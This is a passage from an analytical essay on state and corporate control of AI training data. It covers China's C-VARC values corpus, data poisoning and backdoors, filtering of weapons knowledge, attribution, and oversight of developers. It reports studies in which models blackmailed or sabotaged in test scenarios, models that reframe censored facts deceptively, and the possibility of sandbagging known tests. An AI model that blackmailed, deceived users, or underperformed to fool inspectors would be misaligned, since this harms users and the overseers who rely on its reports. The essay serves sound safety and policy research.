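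Ball and Hackemann reply that alignment techniques serve whoever sets the values. They report that in 2024 China's internet regulator announced a chatbot that would follow Xi Jinping's political philosophy. They consider alignment misused if it violates internationally recognised rights, including access to information, or serves a few powerful people at the expense of everyone else.

Both sides have a point, because "values" is used to cover both social norms and matters of fact. Societies differ on how much adult children owe their parents, and a Chinese answer is as legitimate as a Californian one. Whether soldiers shot protesters in Beijing in 1989 is a question of fact. The argument about foreign influence can justify a corpus that changes how a model answers questions about norms, but it doesn't justify hiding facts.

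Even for real questions of value, somebody needs the authority to choose. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) distinguishes how well a system meets its objectives from whether anyone had the right to set them. In a simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, their process stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, but they assumed that people acting in good faith held 75 percent of the seats on the deciding committee. Where a ruling party appoints the committee, the party's critics would dispute that assumption.

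### How researchers built C-VARC

The claim that a chosen corpus can correct a model's values is the easiest to test, and the Chinese Value Rule Corpus (C-VARC) is a well-documented attempt. In *C-VARC*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), who work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and other institutions, divided the twelve core socialist values, among them democracy, freedom and equality, into 50 narrower ones. They then collected 257,609 rules of conduct, each a short judgement about an action. An invented example would be "It is wrong to keep money you find in the street."

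About 27 percent of the draft rules came from two English-language collections that mostly reflect Western life. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B selected the rules in those collections that fitted the Chinese framework, and extracted the other draft rules from Chinese material, including People's Daily and the question-and-answer site Zhihu. Haslett and colleagues had tested the same Qwen model and found that it answered more like Americans than like Chinese people, so it was an odd choice for deciding which Western rules fitted a Chinese framework.

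Forty people reviewed 36,000 of the rules, about 14 percent of the draft. Two reviewers checked each rule independently, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed very often, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.85 (a score that discounts agreement by chance and has a maximum of 1). They checked whether each rule was well formed and consistent with the official framework, not whether they agreed with the rule or thought the public would. They rewrote rules that conflicted with the framework, whereas Beltoft and colleagues would have had them consider keeping a minority version.

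The reviewers removed 1,980 of 36,000 rules (5.5 percent) as unrelated to the values. A language model then helped to review the other 226,000, using the human decisions as examples, and less than half a percent were removed. If these rules were irrelevant as often as those in the human review, roughly 11,000 irrelevant rules are still in the corpus, though the estimate is uncertain because the 36,000 were not a simple random sample. The second stage also rewrote about 17 percent of its rules, compared with 4 percent in the human review, so a language model probably shaped much of the final wording.

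### What C-VARC's evaluations show

Wu and colleagues first tested whether Chinese people recognise the corpus's values. Seven models and five Chinese volunteers read 170 scenarios and chose between a response based on a C-VARC rule, one based on a contrasting rule from the English collections, and an unrelated one. The table shows how often they chose the C-VARC response, and the models' averages are calculated from the individual results.

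| Subject | Three Chinese models | Four American models | Five Chinese people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 100 percent | 99 percent | 100 percent |
| Suicide | 97 percent | 95 percent | 97 percent |
| Firearms | 91 percent | 83 percent | 98 percent |
| Prejudice | 91 percent | 79 percent | 80 percent |
| Surrogacy | 89 percent | 59 percent | 96 percent |
| Politics | 84 percent | 37 percent | 86 percent |

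The answers about drugs were nearly unanimous, so they reveal little about Chinese values in particular. The answers about surrogacy and politics are more informative, because the Chinese models' answers match those of the Chinese volunteers and the American models' answers often don't. But five volunteers can't represent a country, and they may have been reluctant to reject an official political position in a study of this kind. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the models tested, also wrote the scenarios.

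The researchers also looked for rules that clash, such as duties to a friend and to an employer that nobody could meet at once. They found 80,901 pairs and generated five dilemmas from each. On a sample of 10,998 dilemmas, 17 models failed to agree 65 percent of the time. Each dilemma has one option that follows the first rule, one that follows the second, and a distractor. A model can obey the corpus and still choose either of the first two, because a list of values doesn't determine which one takes priority when they conflict.

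In the last test, the researchers prepared two sets of 5,000 questions and answers, one built from the names of values alone and the other from C-VARC's concrete rules. They fine-tuned two small models on each set and scored them on CMoralEval, a Chinese test of moral judgement.

| | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.5 percent | 62.9 percent |
| After training based on value names | 83.1 percent | 53.1 percent |
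| After training based on C-VARC rules | 86.1 percent | 66.0 percent |

Concrete rules clearly worked better than abstract names. But this result supports official corpora less than it appears to, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote all the answers and saw only the questions, not the rules. The values in the answers therefore came from DeepSeek, and C-VARC determined only what the questions were about.

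Some of the improvement may not reflect a change in values. Qwen3-8B's score on an exam of general academic knowledge rose from 52 to 74 percent after either kind of training. Five thousand ethical questions can't have taught it that much chemistry or law, so the training probably made it better at giving answers in the expected form. On a third test, of safety and responsibility, its score fell slightly after the C-VARC training.

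A smaller project, *CMV-LLM*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on Chinese data to match "China's mainstream values". Its model card says the model reflects those values more accurately than several popular models, but gives no scores. Still, the project shows that someone who wants a model with official values can start from an American one.

### Official values and what people tell surveys

C-VARC's rules follow the official list of values. The survey studies don't directly show whether the Chinese public holds the same values, because they compare people with models, not with the list. Wu and colleagues say the corpus does not represent every value in Chinese society.

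Agreement on single words such as "harmony" or "honesty" would be easy to find and would mean little, since few people anywhere oppose them. People start to disagree when the questions are more specific. For example, *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of LLM-based Public Opinion Simulation* (2025) includes the survey statement that traditional Chinese classics should be the basic education material for children. A person could accept all twelve core values and either agree or disagree with that statement.

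Data is also missing for the most useful questions. Haslett and colleagues could not use some World Values Survey items, such as those on political regimes, because they had no answers from Chinese participants. Official and private opinion seem most likely to differ on these subjects. Even with the data, a researcher would have to allow for people who give an interviewer safe answers instead of their real opinions.

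The public also does not have a single set of values. On one of the two questionnaires, individual Americans were slightly closer to the average Chinese answers than individual Chinese people were. A corpus written for "the Chinese public" would have to favour some Chinese people over others.

In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked three small models to answer survey questions as 63 kinds of people from the United States, Poland and China. The Chinese model, Qwen3-4B, imitated Chinese people worse than any model imitated Americans or Poles. They then fine-tuned the Polish model on the five groups it had imitated worst, all of them American. Its answers for all five improved, but the five groups it imitated worst were now all elderly Chinese people.

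### Do taught values carry over to new situations?

A state that pays for a values corpus presumably wants it to affect how a model handles questions the corpus doesn't cover. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on this. It studied fictional scenarios in which the model could blackmail someone or sabotage a rival to achieve its goal. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, did so 22 percent of the time.

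Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15 percent. When the researchers used answers that also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faced a dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, worked equally well and also improved behaviour on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's values and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent.

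If national values behave similarly, a bank of sensitive questions with approved answers would teach a model little beyond those questions, while essays that argue for the official view would influence its answers more broadly. The order of training may matter too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models identical fine-tuning and got different values, because the models had earlier been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A foreign company that fine-tunes a Chinese open-weight model might therefore get results that depend partly on documents the company has never seen. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites related research in which further fine-tuning quickly erased fine-tuned behaviour but not what a model had learned in pretraining.

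These successes came from methods that researchers had refined over many attempts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw a similar problem when Claude behaved worse in a scenario that gave the AI a different name.

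Training can also change values that nobody meant to change. Liu and colleagues took 66 values from Anthropic's published principles and trained separate copies of four models on one value each, then measured how far each copy moved on the other values. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the models' internal activity worked better, with a correlation of 0.45. Officials who choose values by reading a list therefore can't tell what else they will change without training the model and measuring the results.

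### Does learning to reframe make a model less honest?

A model that openly refuses to answer withholds information but doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. One model in the vision-language study called the tanks near Tiananmen Square a military parade, which gives the user a false belief. If the training data never contained the truth, the model is merely wrong. The concern about honesty arises when a model could give the true answer but has been trained to give a different one. Such a model might also become more likely to mislead people about other subjects, such as company accounts or drug side effects.

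None of the experiments described here directly tests whether training a model to avoid or reframe true political statements affects its honesty on other subjects. The indirect evidence is mixed.

Liu and colleagues cite research in which training on a narrow task changed a model's behaviour broadly, and other work in which training a model to be more empathetic made it more likely to promote conspiracy theories. Kutasov and colleagues found that models invented fewer facts about Claude's principles when they learned those principles from documents rather than from question-and-answer examples. The researchers suggest that the examples may teach a model that it makes things up when asked about the subject. If so, a model fine-tuned on official answers that contradict its pretraining could learn the same habit.

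On the other hand, if good values often fail to spread beyond the training examples, bad habits may not spread either. DeepSeek-R1 skips its usual reasoning on censored subjects, which suggests a separate routine for those subjects rather than a general change. A state would then have what it presumably wants, a censored model that is still reliable about chemistry.

An experiment could settle much of this. Researchers would fine-tune three copies of one base model on the same political questions, with accurate answers for the first copy, open refusals for the second and official reframings for the third. They would then test all three on medicine, accounting and their own mistakes, using facts that the base model consistently stated correctly before fine-tuning. If the third copy gave more false answers than the second, that would show that reframing does harm that refusal does not.

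### Values chosen by companies

The same argument and the same doubts apply to private developers, who also choose values and train them in. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* publicly states the values the company wants Claude to have, and says that Claude may not always live up to them. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) uses 300,000 conversations to measure how the values Claude expresses vary between models and languages. Publishing the principles lets outsiders compare them with the model's behaviour, but the public wrote neither Anthropic's principles nor the official list behind C-VARC.

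Some companies are less orderly. Ball and Hackemann describe how Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disagreed with from his company's chatbot, Grok, and its tone quickly changed afterwards. A government usually needs a law, a regulator and cooperative companies to make a similar change.

Companies also have their own interests. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) focuses on assistants that people come to rely on over time while the developer keeps control, because the developer can use that control to benefit itself at the user's expense. A chatbot that gently discourages people from cancelling a subscription would be aligned with its developer, but tests of its politics would not reveal this behavior.

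A company's claim to choose its model's values rests mainly on its customers' freedom to leave. This is a real difference from China, where every public chatbot has to meet the same content rules, but it matters less if the alternatives are much alike. A user who dislikes Claude's values can switch to Gemini or Qwen, but those models also lean towards American answers on the questionnaires that Haslett and colleagues used.

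## Using training-data rules to oversee safety

Training-data records could also help safety overseers, such as regulators or outside auditors, address dangers unrelated to political opinions. They could use the records to find malicious data planted in a corpus, keep weapons knowledge out of a model, trace a harmful behaviour to its source, or check a developer's claims. China's rules already make developers keep much of the paperwork these tasks require, although developers screen the data mainly for other things.

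### Finding planted data

Data poisoning can create a backdoor, so that a model behaves normally until a message contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests usually miss the backdoor because testers don't know the phrase.

Souly, Rando and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the corpus. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share, which would make the largest models very hard to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 documents in each corpus to teach a fairly harmless backdoor, which made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size. In the largest corpus,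 of 260 billion tokens, 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the text.

The experiment leaves some room for optimism. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a second backdoor, which switched the model's language. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors survive the safety training that commercial models receive. Backdoors that produce more complicated behaviour might also require more poisoned documents.

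China's manual check is weak at finding rare material of any kind, so it would almost certainly miss the 250 planted documents. At 1,000 tokens per document, a sample of 4,000 documents from the largest corpus in the experiment would have about a 1 in 260 chance of including even one of them. The software check covers a tenth of the data, so it would probably reach about 25 of them. But it checks for the 29 listed risks, and a planted document need not contain any.

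Checking each source has a different weakness, because attackers can put text on websites they don't own. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with public comment sections and estimated that an attempt to plant text on a random web page had about a 0.13 percent chance of reaching a typical corpus. The chance is low because most pages take no comments and developers' filters discard most of those that do. Even so, 0.13 percent of pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of one large open corpus. A targeted page might belong to a respectable newspaper that easily passes the 5 percent test, and its recorded web address would lead an investigator to the newspaper rather than the commenter.

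Graf and colleagues also trained small models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival. After ordinary fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 percent of the effect and the larger ones kept less than 15 percent. Fine-tuning may offer some protection against planted opinions, but this result does not show that fine-tuning would remove a backdoor.

Reading the data more carefully may not help much. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), planted fine-tuning data got past an AI reviewer that knew the attack's subject. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes most defences used during training as largely ineffective against poisoned examples that look normal. Some methods, such as the one in *GradSentry* (2026), measure how each fine-tuning example would change the model. An inspector needs both the data and the model to do this, but a Chinese filing gives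 officials a description of the data and test accounts for the chatbot.

The State Administration for Market Regulation named poisoning as one of the main risks in the 2024 draft of the companion standard on training data. GB/T 45654 also requires developers to inspect the model itself regularly for backdoors and to deal with any they find, for example by further training. But the assessor checks only that the developer has a method and has kept records of using it, so a developer with a poor method could pass every year without finding anything.

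Source records become more useful once someone discovers an attack, because the developer can then find everything else from the same supplier or website.

### Keeping weapons knowledge out of a model

The evidence is better for removing hazardous knowledge before training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on certain biological subjects. They used relatively harmless knowledge as a stand-in for what a weapons-maker would need. A keyword list flagged about 8 percent of the pretraining documents. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, while another used a small classifier to keep some harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

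On the harder of two biology tests, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and their scores in other subjects did not drop. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material, whereas earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. But the filtered models could still use the information if a user or search tool put it in the prompt.

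Later work suggests that this protection is cheaper to remove than it first appeared. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) calculates that someone who already had suitable data could undo it with less than $100 of computing. The paper also tests filtering on models that predict protein properties. Leaving out viral proteins made these models, especially the larger ones, worse at predictions about viruses, but restoring the lost performance took at most about $80 of computing.

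Getting suitable data may be the bigger obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues note that the research dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make, and that assembling truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise. O'Brien has since warned that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, and worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

Other experiments show how much the results depend on the filter. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). A model's score on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing, without a significant loss elsewhere. Adding the classifier that was most accurate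 on artificial examples to the filter for real web pages did not help, and the hazardous-knowledge score rose slightly. An inspector should therefore be wary of a filter that has passed only its developer's own test.

A filter can also remove whole documents or just the relevant tokens (words or parts of words). *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared the two methods by removing medical content. Removing only the medical tokens made the largest model predict medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one 7,000th of the computing power. For removing whole documents, the fraction was about one thirtieth. China's 5 percent rule is cruder than either method because it accepts or rejects entire sources, although developers must then filter what remains.

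Developers can do more than leave material out. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to be worse at medical text while it learned everything else. To catch up with an unfiltered model, the model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one whose training data had only been filtered.

Filtering seems to work less well on attitudes than on knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents but can pick up a tendency such as rudeness without needing any particular fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. In *No Safe Dose* (2026), image models produced some unsafe pictures even when their training set contained no images flagged by the filter, and further training on safe pictures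 made the problem worse.

By this measure, the priorities in China's list of 31 risks are nearly backwards. The list covers political and discriminatory content in detail, where support for filtering is weaker, but has no entry for weapons capable of mass casualties, where support is stronger. The nearest entries are promoting terrorism, endangering national security and the catch-all for illegal content. These might not cover a scientific paper about a dangerous virus, which doesn't promote terrorism and may be legal. The list also doesn't mention AI systems escaping human control.

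Chinese officials recognise both dangers in the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published in September 2025 under the internet regulator's guidance. It covers knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as well as loss of human control, but it is advisory and sets no pass mark for a corpus. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for better monitoring of AI risks only in general terms. Companies preparing a filing therefore still have much clearer instructions on separatism than on pathogens.

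### Tracing a harmful behaviour to its source

If a chatbot starts giving dangerous medical advice, its developer will want to know which training data caused this. Source records can narrow the search, but someone still has to work out which of billions of items contributed.

The most reliable way to test whether particular data caused a behaviour is to remove the data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) reports a small example in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model received extra reward during reinforcement learning for answering one nonsense word with another. Leaving out the responses that had earned the extra reward made the behaviour 15 to 35 percentage points less common, while leaving out the same number of random responses made no difference. Repeating pretraining for every suspicion would be prohibitively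 expensive for a large commercial model.

Methods that need less computation estimate each example's influence. Many compare the direction in which an example changed the model's parameters with the direction that would produce the behaviour. When Nautiyal tried this on the nonsense word, it scored more than four times the level of chance, but ranking training steps by the size of the change alone did about as well. When he tried to identify individual responses, the answers differed from one run to the next.

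Tracing a fact may be easier. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine models on invented encyclopedia articles, asked questions about them and then tried to find the article behind each answer. On average, their method put the right article in its top ten 52 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the best ordinary search method. The method searched a known collection of articles, so an investigator with only a list of web addresses would do much worse. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes a method that uses the model's internal activity to trace harmful answers to documents and even to particular phrases.

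Some behaviour has no single source in the training data. Nautiyal cites research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its users, which found that the cause was spread across the whole fine-tuning set. Removing it would have meant discarding much of the data.

The metadata and batch labels in China's companion standard are still useful, because every tracing method requires a record of what data the model was trained on and, ideally, when. But to trace problems less obvious than a bad supplier or a corrupted batch, an investigator would also need the text itself and copies of the model saved at different points in training, which the data records don't provide.

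### Data written by other models

Machine-generated text is a particular problem for tracing, because a model may pass on traits to models trained on its text even when nobody can see those traits in it. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told a small OpenAI model that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences on unrelated subjects. They discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning or mentioned the animal, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. This copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than one trained on paraphrases from a model without that instruction. The effect was almost as strong when the sentences it paraphrased insulted dolphins.

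This effect, known as subliminal learning, may be less of a threat than it sounds. It was strong for only two of the five animals, and the teacher and student were the same model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight models and found that the effect depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the parameters. It disappeared when the whole model was trained, and usually faded when the opening instructions differed between training and testing. Pretraining normally adjusts all the parameters, so a corpus such as CCI 4.0 may be safer than the dolphin experiment suggests.

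Where the effect does occur, however, checking the text for prohibited content does not help. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model generated the data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The Chinese companion standard requires such a record for fine-tuning data but not for pretraining data. In its template for the public summary, the EU asks developers to name any models on the market that generated their synthetic data, while California asks only whether they used synthetic data.

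Even a complete record of training data usually names only the immediate source. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on the answers DeepSeek wrote for C-VARC could record DeepSeek as the source, but not the pages or other models that DeepSeek had learned from. Crawled pages are harder to trace, since the people who post them often don't disclose that a chatbot wrote them. A company that copied answers from a competitor's chatbot may have broken the competitor's terms of use, which gives it a good reason to keep the record vague.

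### Checking what developers claim

A developer might claim that it removed weapons knowledge, avoided using a pirate library or found no poisoned data. In China, officials can ask for records to support such a claim, but the public can't.

The position in the United States is almost the reverse. Developers publish more about safety, but mostly choose what to include. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had mentioned filtering harmful data, but that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. Chen and colleagues describe their experiment in much more detail, but it does not show that Anthropic uses the same filter for its released models. A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but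 not to open their training data to inspectors.

A typical disclosure leaves many questions unanswered. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, pornography and sensitive personal information from the pretraining data, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training runs. This is reasonably candid, but an outsider can't verify any of it from the description.

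The EU requires developers to publish a summary of their training data and lets the AI Office demand fuller, confidential documentation of where the data came from and how they selected and cleaned it. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Under the safety chapter of the voluntary code, these risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and loss of control, and filtering training data is one possible safeguard.

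| | China | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the data | Detailed records for assessors and officials | Public summary, with more for the AI Office on request | Public summary in California, otherwise mostly voluntary |
| Weapons knowledge and loss of control | In national guidance, but not in the list of 31 risks | In the code's safety chapter | In companies' own policies, which the largest must publish in California |
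| Main gap for outsiders | No public summary of the corpus | Little detail on safety filtering | No general right to inspect the corpus |

An overseer can test whether a model lacks certain knowledge without seeing the training corpus, but the scores can mislead. On the public biology test that O'Brien and colleagues started from, always choosing the longest of the four answers gets 46 percent right. They had to drop the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. A developer could also train a model to do badly on a known test, so an overseer would want private questions and permission to fine-tune the model to see how quickly the knowledge returns.

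An inspector could test a filter directly by adding a few hundred known documents to the raw data and counting how many get through. The test would work equally well for weapons knowledge and political content, and the inspector would not have to read the whole corpus. The results would be stronger evidence than the records that Chinese assessors sample now.

Attribution methods are less suitable for settling disputes. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports the claim they want to make about a dataset's influence. A regulator that wants to use such evidence should choose the method before anyone sees the results.

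Publishing everything would also create dangers. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents their filter had removed. It makes sense to give a regulator or auditor confidential access to hazardous material. The public could still see how much was removed, the filter's error rate and the results of outside tests.

Much of this oversight may not apply to open-weight models. A company that only publishes weights and runs no public service in mainland China may never have to show Chinese officials its data records. The EU exempts many open models, though not the most capable ones, from some of its documentation duties. A company that fine-tunes someone else's weights can keep complete records of its own data and still know almost nothing about the pretraining data, where hazardous knowledge usually comes from.

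### Whether content control helps safety inspection

On an optimistic view, a state that can check a corpus for separatism can learn to check it for anything else. Chinese developers could adapt their existing screening routines and records, and officials already have experience of testing models before release. Adding weapons knowledge would require extending the list of content to screen for, defining the new category well and retraining the classifiers. The screening would take little computing power, judging by O'Brien and colleagues' filter, which used less than 1 percent of their training compute.

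That low cost also weakens part of the argument that content control diverts effort from safety. The same computers can screen for political content and for information about pathogens. Staff are harder to share, because an annotator who can recognise a banned slogan may not recognise a dangerous laboratory technique. The standard's keyword targets cover political and discriminatory content but not weapons, so a company seeking approval will probably hire and train people to screen for the topics the targets cover.

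The more serious objection is that the rules may discourage candour. If an engineer discovers that someone has poisoned a corpus, the company might prefer to repair the model quietly. An investigation could require it to hand over source lists, user records and data samples, and the same regulator could then find political material that the company had missed. Western developers also have reasons to stay silent, above all copyright lawsuits, but a Chinese company risks losing its permission to operate.

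There is no direct evidence on how often this happens, and none of the experiments on poisoning or filtering studied how companies behave under inspection. The rules probably build a useful capacity to keep records, but much less capacity to find the dangers that safety researchers worry about most. A separate channel for reporting poisoning and hazardous knowledge, with a promise not to use the reports to enforce political content rules, would make it less risky for companies to be candid. Companies would have to believe that promise, which would be hard because the regulator that approves their chatbots also polices what the chatbots say.
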